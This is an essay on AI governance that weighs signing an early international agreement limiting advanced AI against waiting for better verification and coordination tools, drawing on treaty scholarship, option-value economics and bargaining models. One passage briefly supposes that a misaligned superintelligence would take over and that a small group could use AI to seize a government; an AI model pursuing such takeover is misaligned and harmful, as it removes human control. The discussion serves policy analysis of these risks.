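# Hedging between acting early and waiting for better coordination tools

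## Sign now or wait: the argument and its premises

Two rival powers are each building advanced AI, and each worries about what the other will do with it. They could sign an agreement this year that limits the most dangerous work, knowing that neither can check the other very well. Or they could wait for better ways to negotiate, inspect and enforce, then try for a stronger agreement. Companies and coalitions of states face similar choices, but two powers are the simplest case.

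An *early agreement* is one that the parties sign with today's tools for negotiation, verification and enforcement. *Verification* means the methods each party uses to check that the others comply. *Coordination tools* are technologies, many of them AI-enabled, that help parties find, check, enforce or adjudicate agreements. Examples include AI mediators and monitoring systems that confirm compliance without exposing secrets. The *window* is the period in which the parties can still reach and keep a given agreement.

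*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement for acting early. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as an extinction risk. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and monitors runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because the tamper-resistant mechanisms that could do some of their work would still have to be developed. Scher and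 colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if states implemented it when the paper was written, but that progress in AI could make it less so.

### Promises without a court

States have no judge above them to enforce their agreements, as firms do when a contract is broken. *Reciprocity in international relations* (1986) explains that cooperation between states therefore cannot depend on centralized enforcement and has to be compatible with self-help. Each state keeps its promises for as long as keeping them looks better than breaking them, often because it fears retaliation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of satellite reconnaissance, where each side leaves the other's spy satellites alone because it would otherwise lose its own. The threat of retaliation only works if both sides expect to go on dealing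 with each other and care how those dealings turn out.

The other common sanction is loss of reputation. In *The Design of International Agreements*, Guzman (2003) points out that when a state loses its reputation for keeping its word, the victim of the breach gains little or nothing, whereas court-awarded damages give the victim what the breaker loses. So the more binding the two sides make their agreement, the greater their combined loss if one of them breaks it. Guzman uses this to explain why states so often leave out provisions that would make their promises more credible.

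Any agreement of this kind has four jobs to get done: finding terms, checking compliance, enforcing the terms and settling disputes.

Agreeing on terms is hard. Fearon observes that there are almost always many possible treaties that every side would prefer to no treaty, that the sides rank them differently, and that each hides how little it would accept. In the AI case, Scher and colleagues admit that their draft would give up the American technological lead, and an American negotiator would presumably want something in return. Checking compliance, in the same draft, means locating existing chips, tracking new ones and watching what monitored facilities do with them. Enforcement runs from sanctions and visa bans up to disrupting another state's superintelligence project. Somebody also has to settle disputes. For example, inspectors might find a facility running at full load, whose owner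 claims that the chips are serving an existing model to customers while the other power claims that they are training a new one.

States often sign agreements that skip one or more of these jobs. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) took a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations and found that just over half provide for monitoring and about half for dispute resolution. Almost half of the economic and human rights agreements include formal punishments, but a much lower share of the security agreements do. An AI agreement with gaps would therefore not be unusual. But Koremenos argues that states fit the provisions to the problem. A treaty on technical standards needs no punishment clause, because nobody gains by defecting once the parties have picked a standard, whereas the gains from cheating on an AI limit could be enormous. Disarmament is probably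 the closer comparison, and 63 percent of disarmament agreements involve an intergovernmental organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

### The case for signing early

The argument has four premises.

1. The window may close while the parties wait.
2. A missed window cannot be reopened.
3. The parties can revise an early agreement when better tools arrive.
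4. A flawed early agreement costs less than a missed window.

Therefore the parties should sign early.

The first premise is only a claim about probability. Scher and colleagues name three developments that become more likely with delay and could rule out robust verification: rapid feedback loops in AI progress, the spread of hardware, and the loosening of supply-chain bottlenecks. A shift in power could also end the chance of an agreement. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, gives an example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins the race to superintelligence. Each might well prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer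 has a reason to make the promise.

The claim that a missed window stays shut is much stronger, and it best fits deals that work like insurance. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards there is no deal to make. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) puts power-sharing between rivals in this class, because it depends on neither knowing who will come out ahead, and concludes that the parties must make such deals early or never. The claim seems to fit less well when a window closes because chips have become too widespread to track, since a new detection method might in principle reopen it.

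Agreements between states commonly allow for revision. The typical agreement in Koremenos's sample has a finite duration, and states that fear uncertain outcomes usually leave themselves a way to renegotiate or withdraw. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the training thresholds after their agreement takes effect. But a right to reopen the terms does not guarantee better ones. Forethought, in a 2026 essay that favours some early deals, warns that a party that has grown stronger by the expiry date will get more favourable terms, and that both sides may compete for advantage beforehand until the original deal collapses.

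The last premise compares two harms, and people will mostly judge their size by what they already believe about AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft forgoes some beneficial AI, opens some paths to authoritarian abuse, risks leaking sensitive information and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who expects a missed window to mean a somewhat worse treaty five years later has little reason to agree.

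Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not strictly follow. It also depends on how likely the window is to close, how soon better tools will arrive, and how good they will be. If the window has a one percent chance of closing and excellent tools are due next spring, waiting is the better bet. The argument also assumes that an early agreement is on offer and that the parties would keep it long enough for it to matter. Scher and colleagues conceded that the political will did not exist. An essay in Persuasion called an agreement on superintelligence "well within the reach of existing tools of statecraft" but also conceded that Washington had minimal appetite for international cooperation.

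In Fearon's model, parties who care more about the future find an agreement easier to enforce, but they also have more reason to fight over its terms, because the terms will bind them for longer. Two powers could therefore agree that they should sign early and still bargain until it is too late.

### The case for waiting

The opposing argument has three premises.

1. Better tools are coming, and they will make possible a stronger agreement than the parties can reach or keep today.
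2. Bad terms persist.
3. A failed agreement spoils the next one.

Therefore the parties should wait.

Forethought's 2026 essay is moderately hopeful about better coordination tools. Its candidates include AI systems that hold a government to terms it has accepted, even against its later interests, and ways to verify compliance without passing on compromising information. If these work, powers that can manage only a weak limit today could manage a strong one later. The essay also concedes that such mechanisms would be relatively untested early in an intelligence explosion (the period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development) and might seem too strange to the officials who would have to rely on them. Stronger enforcement may also have a drawback. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites some evidence from private contracting that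 coercive sanctions may crowd out the parties' own enforcement.

The worry about bad terms is *lock-in*, where terms or outcomes become very hard to change later, whether or not they are good. Forethought's 2025 paper shows that early rules matter by pointing out that the last significant international agreement on outer space lasted nearly 60 years effectively unchanged. The example is equally good evidence that early mistakes can last, and negotiators working now would be likely to make some. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series of proposals for AI tools, opens by admitting that foresight about AI is very limited. The serious complaint about an agreement's terms is that a party's reasoning was flawed when it signed, not that it came out worse, since every insurance contract has a loser in hindsight.

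Guzman's account of reputation explains how the third premise could hold. A state that breaks its word loses standing, so others have less reason to believe its next promise, and the injured party recovers nothing. Weak verification could make this worse, because two honest parties may come to suspect each other and have no way to settle the question. How often a failed agreement harms later talks is a historical question. An agreement that expires on schedule need not have this effect.

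### Both sides appeal to irreversibility

Advocates of signing early fear losing the chance for good, while advocates of waiting fear being permanently bound by poor terms. Both sides can cite the advice to avoid irreversible steps, so it doesn't decide between them. The choice depends on which irreversible outcome is more likely and which is worse, and the answer depends a good deal on what the agreement contains.

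Forethought's 2025 paper suggests, for example, that states might agree not to send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System for now, so that society has longer to work out how to govern settlement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would likewise delay superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Agreements like these keep later choices open if they hold. A permanent division of future resources between two powers would remove those choices, so the objection from bad terms applies much more strongly to it. But a pause can also create some lock-in. The draft gives the United States and China the first seats on an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and founding members seldom give up such seats voluntarily.

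### When to negotiate, when to be bound, when to build the tools

"Sign now or wait" runs together three decisions that the parties can take at different times.

A government that refuses to sign a treaty before verification improves still has good reason to start negotiating now. Negotiating doesn't commit it to the eventual terms. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and according to Forethought's 2025 paper, superintelligence may not speed this up much. Scher and colleagues want draft measures ready before world leaders decide to act, for much the same reason.

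An agreement can bind its parties gradually. Scher and colleagues describe a staged implementation in which obligations increase slowly from the present situation to the full agreement, so a first signature need not bind a party to everything at once.

Building the tools makes sense on almost any view, because early signers need them to improve their agreement and everyone else is waiting for them before signing. When they arrive is also partly a choice. Forethought's 2025 paper argues that work done now, such as gathering data to train particular capabilities, could bring useful AI assistance forward, and that even a few months might be enormously valuable. However, an agreement that halts AI progress may also delay the tools that were supposed to improve it. The draft by Scher and colleagues reduces this problem by leaving current AI in use and having the coalition develop on-chip monitoring,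 but a tool that needs a much more capable model would still be delayed.

The real dispute is therefore about when to be bound, and how tightly.

That date is pressing because AI may change faster than governments can negotiate. Forethought estimated in 2025 that, if current trends held until AI research effort matched the human total, AI effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, while human effort grows by less than 5 percent. It concluded that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. To show how little time this would leave for decisions, it imagined the twentieth century running ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. Scher and colleagues report that some independent experts' median dates for AI that automates AI research fall between 2028 and 2033. If those dates are roughly right, a treaty that takes several years to negotiate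 leaves little time to spare. The same progress that would deliver better coordination tools could also shift power between the rivals or make verification infeasible, so waiting for the tools means running those risks.

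## The value of waiting when the chance to agree can be lost

Since the 1970s, economists have studied a similar choice between taking a step that is hard to undo and waiting to learn more, mostly using examples about land and factories. They found that keeping a choice open until more is known has a value of its own, called *option value*, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The standard examples assume that the decision-maker can always come back later. Two rival powers may not be able to, so option value may not favour waiting for better coordination tools.

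### Why irreversible choices reward patience

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Henry, in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974), developed the idea for choices such as whether to build on wild land. The owner of a wild valley can still develop it next year, but can't make it wild again afterwards. A planner who is unsure what the valley is worth may learn more in the meantime, but she can use what she learns only if the valley is still wild. Fisher and Hanemann, in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (1986), state that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will understate the benefit of preservation and lean too far towards immediate development. Economists call the benefit she leaves out *quasi-option value*, and the pull towards delay the *irreversibility effect*. Neither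 depends on a dislike of risk, so both apply even to a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest yields 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Waiting and then clearing it for farmland yields 140 in either case. A planner who waits to find out can preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, this yields 230 on average, compared with 190 for committing today to preserve the forest forever. The extra 40 comes entirely from being able to change course, and it would disappear if waiting taught the planner nothing.

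According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher allowed that their reasoning about forests might apply outside environmental economics, since other decisions also combine uncertainty, new information and irreversibility. A treaty on AI involves all three.

The effect is most reliable for all-or-nothing choices. When a decision-maker can choose how far to go, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. It can fail for people who are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences appears to guarantee a closely related effect whatever the news. The theory is therefore a better guide to whether to sign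 a given agreement than to how strict its limits should be.

### What a year's delay is worth

Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms. A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for news, and they count that lost chance as part of the cost of building. Siddiqui gives an example in the lecture notes *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $200 today. Next year the price will change to $300 or $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10 percent. On average, in today's money, building now is worth $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773. So the firm should wait, even though building today would be profitable.

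The $173 gain is a benefit minus a cost, which Traeger separates in *What's the Option?* (2013). If the firm had to commit today to building next year whatever the price, the project would be worth about $545, or $55 less than building now. Seeing the new price before deciding adds $227. Traeger calls the $227 the quasi-option value and the net $173 the option value as Dixit and Pindyck define it.

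People easily confuse these two figures. The quasi-option value can never be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore news that is no use to her. It can be positive even when she should act at once. Under Traeger's rule, she should act now if doing so is worth more than postponing, where the value of postponing includes both what she might learn and the chance to act later anyway. A government that defends delay only by saying it will know more in two years has not shown that waiting is worth more than acting now.

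The kind of news that might arrive also matters. A factory built today would earn the $300 price just as one built next year would, so the hope of a price rise is no reason to wait. The firm waits to avoid owning a factory if the price falls to $100. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and shows that the price at which a firm should build immediately depends on the size of the possible fall but not on the size of the possible rise. Similarly, if parties to an early agreement could adopt better coordination tools as easily as parties starting afresh, the prospect of those tools would give nobody a reason to wait.

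*Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* finds that a firm is generally less willing to invest now if it can expand later, and more willing if it can sell its assets later. By analogy, a withdrawal clause should make a government more willing to sign early, though it may also make the agreement worth less, because the other side can use the same clause.

It is unclear how large option value is in practice. The OECD found only a handful of environmental studies that estimate it. One, on Costa Rican forests, found that option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than an accurate ordinary valuation. Another, a small survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, found that the ability to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what respondents would pay on average for the improvement. These results are too few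 and too different to support many conclusions about treaties.

### An option that can expire

In the widget example, the firm knows it can still build next year. Suppose instead that a competitor might take the only suitable site. Siddiqui mentions that the threat of entry by other firms may lower the value of waiting, and we can use his numbers to calculate by how much. If the opportunity disappears with probability h, waiting is worth $773 × (1 − h), while building today is still worth $600. The two are equal when h is about 22 percent. Above that, the firm should build now, even though it would learn just as much from next year's price as before.

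That 22 percent is the *break-even probability*, written h*. If the window has this probability of closing, signing now and waiting are worth the same to two powers considering an agreement. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that putting off an action often gradually reduces its total benefits, in addition to the risk of missing a window altogether. Two powers that sign three years late have gone without protection for three years, even if the window never closed.

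### When doing nothing is the irreversible step

Arrow, Fisher and Henry wrote about actions that can't be undone. Fisher and Hanemann later considered the reverse case, in which failing to act is irreversible. In their example, if authorities control the pollution of a lake and then learn that the lake was in no danger, they can let the pollution resume. But if they wait, the lake may pass a point after which stopping the pollution won't restore it.

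A period is *critical* if a decision-maker who fails to act in it expects that acting later could never be worthwhile, whatever she learns. If she acts in that period, she can use new information to stop or adjust, but if she doesn't, the information can't change what she does. The prospect of learning more therefore strengthens the case for acting, although the usual advice is to treat it as a reason to wait.

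Both results depend on comparing the value of future information to someone who has acted with its value to someone who hasn't. Neither value can be negative, but either can be larger. In the wild valley, only someone who waited can use the information, while in the lake at its critical period, only someone who acted can.

Fisher and Hanemann treat a decision as irreversible in practice if nobody would ever find it worthwhile to undo. Allowing a steel mill beside a lake can be irreversible in this sense, even though the mill could physically be converted into a bowling alley. The chance to reach an agreement can be lost in the same way, once one government no longer gains enough from signing.

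The result weakens if the window is sure to stay open for one more round. Fisher and Hanemann consider a case where the damage from inaction becomes irreversible only after a lag, so the decision-maker can still act usefully in the next period. The prospect of learning may then favour either acting now or waiting. Its effect is usually ambiguous when the damage is temporary too, although it favours acting if the system later makes a completely fresh start. An advocate of signing now therefore has to show that the window is reasonably likely to close before the next good chance to sign, not just that it will close eventually.

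Another difference from the lake is that the authorities there can abandon pollution control fairly easily, while a bad AI treaty can do lasting harm. The OECD describes a similar difficulty in climate policy, where nobody can recover money already spent on cutting emissions or reverse the warming that builds up during a delay. In such cases, the general theory doesn't establish whether acting early or waiting is better.

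### A model with two dates

A small model can help compare the two kinds of harm. At the first date, the parties either sign an early agreement or wait. At the second date, they know whether better tools have arrived, and they try to upgrade their agreement or, if they waited, to sign a first one. All values are measured relative to having no agreement, which is worth 0.

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case |
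|---|---|---|
| h | Probability that the window closes while the parties wait | left open |
| p | Probability that better tools arrive by the second date | 0.6 |
| a | Probability that parties who waited then reach a strong first agreement | 0.7 |
| r | Probability that parties with an early agreement then upgrade it to a strong one | 0.5 |
| f | Probability that an early agreement collapses | 0.2 |
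| G | Value of a strong agreement | 100 |
| E | Value of an early agreement that lasts | 30 |
| K | Loss from a collapse | 20 |

The base-case numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Shifts in power, new actors and faster cheating raise h. Technical progress and official trust in the tools determine p, and the rules for changing a treaty affect r. The quality of the early terms and of today's verification affects f and K.

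The value of signing now is:

V(sign) = (1 − f)[prG + (1 − pr)E] − fK

The term (1 − f) is the probability that the early agreement survives. If it does, then with probability pr the tools arrive and the parties use them to upgrade, which gives them G. Otherwise they keep the early agreement and get E. The last term, fK, is the probability of a collapse multiplied by the loss it causes. Any collapse comes before the tools arrive, so a failed agreement can never be upgraded.

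The value of waiting is:

V(wait) = (1 − h)[paG + (1 − p)((1 − f)E − fK)]

The term (1 − h) is the probability that the window is still open at the second date. If it has closed, the parties get nothing. If it is open and the tools have arrived, they reach a strong agreement with probability a, which gives the term paG. If the tools haven't arrived (probability 1 − p), the parties settle for the kind of agreement they could have signed at the start. They gain E if it lasts and lose K if it collapses, which again happens with probability f.

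With the base-case numbers, an early agreement that survives is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30 = 51. Multiplying by the 80 percent chance of survival gives 40.8, and subtracting 4 for the risk of collapse leaves 36.8. Waiting is worth 50(1 − h), where the 50 is 42 from the strong agreement plus 0.4 × 20 = 8 from the fallback. The two options are equal when 1 − h = 0.736, so h* is about 26 percent. The parties should wait if they think the window has less than a 26 percent chance of closing in the meantime, and sign if they think the chance is higher.

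Without any risk of the window closing, waiting comes out ahead by 13.2. A little algebra shows where this lead comes from:

V(wait) − V(sign) = p{[a − (1 − f)r]G − (1 − f)(1 − r)E + fK}, when h = 0

Parties who wait have a 42 percent chance of a strong agreement, compared with 24 percent for those who sign, and that difference is worth 18. Subtract 7.2 because signers whose attempt to upgrade fails still have their early agreement, while parties who waited and failed to agree have nothing. Add 2.4 because parties who wait and see the tools arrive never risk an early collapse. The entire expression is multiplied by p, so if better tools were never going to arrive, waiting would have no advantage and would only postpone the same weak agreement.

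According to the forum post on option value, delay can be worthwhile because the decision will be better informed or because the action itself will have improved. Here, mainly the action improves, so most of the value of waiting isn't strictly quasi-option value. With no risk of the window closing, parties who waited would average 42 if they had to commit today to seeking only a strong agreement. Being able to see whether the tools have arrived, and settle for less if they haven't, adds the other 8. The rest of the case for waiting depends on how good the tools turn out to be.

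### A case where signing is never worse

Signing early is at least as good as waiting, however safe the window is, if an early agreement never collapses (f = 0), upgrading it is at least as likely to succeed as reaching a first strong agreement after waiting (r ≥ a), and having it is no worse than having no agreement (E ≥ 0). A strong agreement is worth something by definition, so G is positive.

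With f = 0, signing is worth prG + (1 − pr)E. Waiting is worth (1 − h)[paG + (1 − p)E]. Give waiting its best chance by setting h to 0, and subtract:

V(sign) − V(wait) = p(r − a)G + p(1 − r)E

Neither term can be negative, because r is at least as large as a in the first, and the second multiplies E by probabilities. So signing is never worse than waiting when h is 0. Raising h doesn't change the value of signing, and it can't raise the value of waiting because the part in square brackets isn't negative. The result therefore holds for every h.

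Intuitively, parties who sign early in this case lose nothing they would have had by waiting. They are at least as likely to reach the strong agreement, and they have the early one to fall back on, so better tools can only help them.

Expecting better tools is therefore not enough to justify waiting. The argument also needs at least one of three claims: that the early agreement has a real chance of collapsing, that upgrading it would be harder than starting afresh, or that its terms would be worse than no agreement. The second claim depends on what will happen in practice, whatever the treaty's text allows. *Decision Flexibility* (2013), which analyses decisions that can be revised after new evidence arrives, points out that the option to revise adds flexibility only if it leads to a better outcome later. A revision clause that either side can block might add very little to r.

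Establishing only one of the claims does not prove that the parties should wait. If the base case had no risk of collapse but upgrading were still harder than starting afresh, signing would be worth 51 and waiting 54(1 − h), where h is the chance of the window closing. Even a 6 percent chance would make signing the better choice.

### What the model leaves out

Real negotiations have more than two dates. The h in the model covers the whole wait, so a modest annual risk can add up. A 10 percent chance of the window closing each year comes to about 27 percent over three years, just past break-even. But more dates can also make waiting more attractive. In Siddiqui's widget example, a firm with one chance to learn should build immediately if the price is above about $249, but if the price can move again the following year, the threshold rises to about $301. Two powers could likewise wait for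 a year, look at the evidence and then decide. The model leaves out both this option and the value of the protection signers have between the dates.

It also treats failure as final, whether parties wait or act early. Parties who wait, get the tools and still can't reach a strong agreement end up with nothing. If they could settle for an early-style agreement at that point, waiting would be worth 53.6(1 − h) and the break-even probability would rise to about 31 percent. Parties whose early agreement collapses don't get another try either. If they could incur the cost K and then start again with the same chances as parties who had waited, the break-even probability would fall to 8 percent. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on the claim that a failed agreement spoils the next one.

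Valuing the upgrade requires similar care, because a shift in power that would stop two parties from signing a first agreement might also stop them from improving an existing one. The formula for signing contains no h, so r has to include that risk. Combining a high h with an optimistic r would count the risk against waiting but leave it out of the upgrade's value.

The parties may have different payoffs. Suppose one power expects to gain only 10 from an early agreement, perhaps because the limits fall mostly on its own projects, and agrees with its rival about everything else. Signing is then worth 25.6 to it and waiting 43.6(1 − h), so its break-even probability is about 41 percent. If both powers believe that the window has a 30 percent chance of closing, this power wants to wait even though its rival wants to sign, and they wait because an agreement needs both. Side payments might persuade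 the reluctant power, but the model has only one set of payoffs and can't show what they would cost. With more parties, there are more ways for such a disagreement to arise.

Signing may also change p. Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives at the same rate whatever the decision-maker does, but they note that people can also learn by acting, which would strengthen the case for acting, or by not acting. Siddiqui notes that when a project's technical cost is uncertain, the first phase may be worth building just to find out more. An early agreement might raise p by giving inspectors practice and creating demand for better monitoring, but it could also lower p by slowing AI progress. If signing raised p from 60 to 70 percent for those who signed, the break-even probability would fall to about 21 percent. If it lowered p to 50 percent, the break-even probability would rise to 32 percent.

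## Windows that close as power shifts and actors multiply

The two-date model left open the value of h, the probability that the window closes while the parties wait. Two developments could make h large. One power might pull so far ahead that it no longer needs a deal, or the number of parties that matter might grow until nobody can bring them all into a deal. Neither would matter much if more capable AI could repair the damage afterwards.

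### What can be left to more capable AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think that most other preparation can wait for it. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence (one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) would take over, so no other plan would matter, while an aligned one would solve the remaining problems better than we could. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems in their 2025 paper for Forethought. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery, for example, there is little point in spending more today on searching for drug candidates by hand.

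For other problems, the help would come too late. A small group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a government. The group would then control superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the old balance of power. The norms governments are setting now on autonomous weapons could affect how many countries build drone armies later. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their research.

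Power-sharing deals can't wait either, because like insurance they need a *veil of ignorance*, meaning that the parties don't yet know who will gain or lose. In the 2025 paper's example, virtually everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that much power from AI, those people will do more to protect their position, and it will be too late to impose the restriction.

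### Two powers that might each win

Forethought's 2026 essay gives a numerical example of the international case. The United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and both know that one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take nearly everything. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning, which would give it 10,000 units and leave the other with 1. Instead of racing, they could agree to take 5,000 units each.

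Racing also gives each side about 5,000 units on average, so the deal is attractive only because the powers are risk-averse. The essay assumes that a power's utility, meaning how much it values its resources, is the base-10 logarithm of the number of units it holds, so each tenfold increase is worth the same. Holding 10,000 units has a utility of 4 and holding 1 unit has a utility of 0, so an even gamble between them has an average utility of 2, the same as holding 100 units for certain. Each power should therefore accept any guaranteed share above 100 units, and the even split offers fifty times that.

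If one power's chance of winning is p, it needs at least 10^(4p) units to give up the race, and its rival needs at least 10^(4(1 − p)). The joint surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units once both have their minimum:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p))

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite's minimum | Rival's minimum | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
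| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At almost any odds short of certainty, some deal is better for both sides than racing. Even a side with a 99 percent chance of winning would take a guaranteed 92 percent of the resources rather than race and risk losing almost everything. But the favourite stops preferring an even split to racing once its chance of winning passes about 92 percent. The window for an equal agreement therefore closes before the window for an unequal one, and a power that falls behind while waiting may still get a treaty, but on much worse terms.

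### What news about the race costs

As they wait, both powers learn more about who is ahead. If they already use everything they know, today's odds must equal the average of the odds they expect to hold tomorrow, since otherwise they would have changed their estimate already. News therefore widens the range of odds they might hold tomorrow without changing the average.

The spreading lowers the expected surplus. Both minimums that the formula subtracts are convex in p, rising faster and faster as a power's chances improve. The surplus curve therefore bends downwards everywhere, so the average surplus at two different odds is lower than the surplus at their average. For example, suppose the favourite has an 80 percent chance, which gives a surplus of 8,409, and news will soon move that chance to 70 or 90 percent with equal probability. The surplus will then be 9,353 or 6,016, which averages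 7,685.

If the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, the favourite may still want to wait. At 80 percent, it would get 5,789 units today. After the news it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble that it values at 6,091. Its rival would get 4,211 today and values waiting at only 3,759. The rival can therefore persuade the favourite to sign early by offering it a larger share. Any deal today that gives the favourite between 6,091 and 6,241 units is better for both than waiting. The 2026 essay concludes that such a deal is always possible in principle, so both sides should want to settle early.

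The fall in the surplus overstates how much they lose by waiting, though, because a deal signed late still shares out all 10,000 units. If two evenly matched powers wait until one of them is a 90 percent favourite and then divide the surplus evenly, the favourite ends up with 6,989 units and the other with 3,011. Neither knows today which it will be, so the gamble is worth 4,587 units to each, compared with 5,000 for signing now. That is a loss of 8 percent, while the surplus falls by 39 percent. If they wait until one is a 99 percent favourite, the gamble is worth 2,052 units to each, and if they wait until the race is over, it is worth 100.

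Most of the damage from waiting comes late in a power shift. Two closely matched powers could spend a year improving their verification tools and lose little if their odds of prevailing change gradually. The danger is a sudden jump in those odds, which is more likely if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

### Risk aversion, agreed odds and enforcement

All these figures assume that leaders are strongly risk-averse. Leaders who cared only about the average number of units would value the race at slightly more than 5,000 and gain nothing from an even split, unless racing itself used up resources. If leaders were less risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of resources, the race would be worth about 2,550 units to each side. Both sides would still prefer an even split, but only until one side's chance of winning passed about 70 percent. Leaders who think their political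 system must prevail might regard half the future as close to a defeat. Forethought's 2025 paper is more hopeful, arguing that AI could create so much wealth that leaders would care more about managing its growth well than about getting a slightly bigger share.

The essay also assumes that the powers agree on the odds. Under the logarithmic assumption, a deal is possible even if both are very overconfident. If each puts its chance of winning at 80 percent, each needs only 1,585 units. If each puts it at 95 percent, each needs 6,310, and there aren't enough units to satisfy both. Under the square-root assumption, the same problem arises once each puts its chance above about 70 percent. Waiting could then help, because shared evidence that the race is close would lower their demands.

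Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. A deal signed at even odds has to hold even if one side later becomes confident that it could take nearly everything by breaking it. A loss of reputation or a round of sanctions wouldn't deter a power in that position. The 2026 essay's first answer is to keep either side from reaching that position. Both would grow in proportion and retaliate against small breaches before they became decisive. This works only if no single breach is enough to win, both sides care about the future, and each can see the other's capabilities, since secret breaches could defeat the arrangement. The essay's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that the United States and the Soviet Union each stayed vulnerable to the other.

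A shift in power therefore raises both h and f, the probability that an early agreement collapses. If the agreement is only a promise that the winner will share, it may just collapse later, once there is a winner. The veil-of-ignorance argument is much stronger for an agreement that also keeps the two sides' power in balance.

### Bargaining before the winners are known

Economists have found a related advantage of early bargaining in pollution treaties, one that doesn't depend on risk aversion. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Na and Shin (1998) argue that coalitions form more easily among similar countries, and that countries are more alike before they learn how a problem will affect them. In their model, three countries decide whether to join a treaty. Cutting pollution costs them all the same, but chance decides which of them benefits most. Before they find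 out, each expects the average benefit and all three join. Afterwards, a treaty among all three is never stable, because at least one would rather stay out and enjoy the others' cuts. Better scientific information can therefore leave the countries worse off as a group.

This result doesn't always hold. Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (a later paper that reuses the title), extended the model to any number of countries. They confirmed the result when countries don't know who will benefit most. When countries don't know how large the benefit will be for everyone, learning first doesn't reduce the number of members, and it helps them choose better cuts. If members can make side payments to those who would otherwise leave, the result reverses once there are ten or more countries, and learning first gives a higher total payoff. Fujita (2005),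 in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, found that, with unrestricted side payments, the timing of negotiations made no significant difference to whether a treaty including everyone was stable.

Governments negotiating about AI face both kinds of uncertainty. They don't know who would win a race, which favours bargaining early. They also don't know how dangerous superintelligence would be for everyone, but in the pollution models that kind of uncertainty is no reason to rush. Finus and Pintassilgo also consider countries that join a treaty before learning and decide how much pollution to cut afterwards. This keeps the larger membership when countries don't know who will benefit most, and does as well as learning first when they don't know the size of the common benefit. Two AI powers could similarly commit to a treaty now and set some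 of its limits later.

Side payments would probably help less with AI than with pollution. One country can pay another to cut its emissions this year. But a power about to win the race to superintelligence would give up a share of nearly everything by making a deal, and its rival may own nothing today that could compensate it. The rival could promise to pay later, but that promise would have the same enforcement problem.

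### When there are too many parties to bind

The pollution models also show why the number of actors matters. In Finus and Pintassilgo's model, when countries have identical expectations, the stable treaty has three members whether the world has three countries or thirty. As more countries join, staying out becomes more attractive, because outsiders benefit from the members' cuts without paying for any. Outsiders to an AI agreement would gain a further advantage if they could overtake members who were holding back.

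Fujita finds that a treaty's stability depends on how the remaining members respond when one country leaves. If they keep cooperating, a treaty including everyone is unstable with four or more countries, even with side payments. If a single departure ends everyone's cooperation, the treaty can be stable with any number, because a country that leaves loses the benefit of the others' restraint. But this threat also punishes every member that kept its word, and with hundreds of parties, one would probably soon leave out of recklessness or by mistake.

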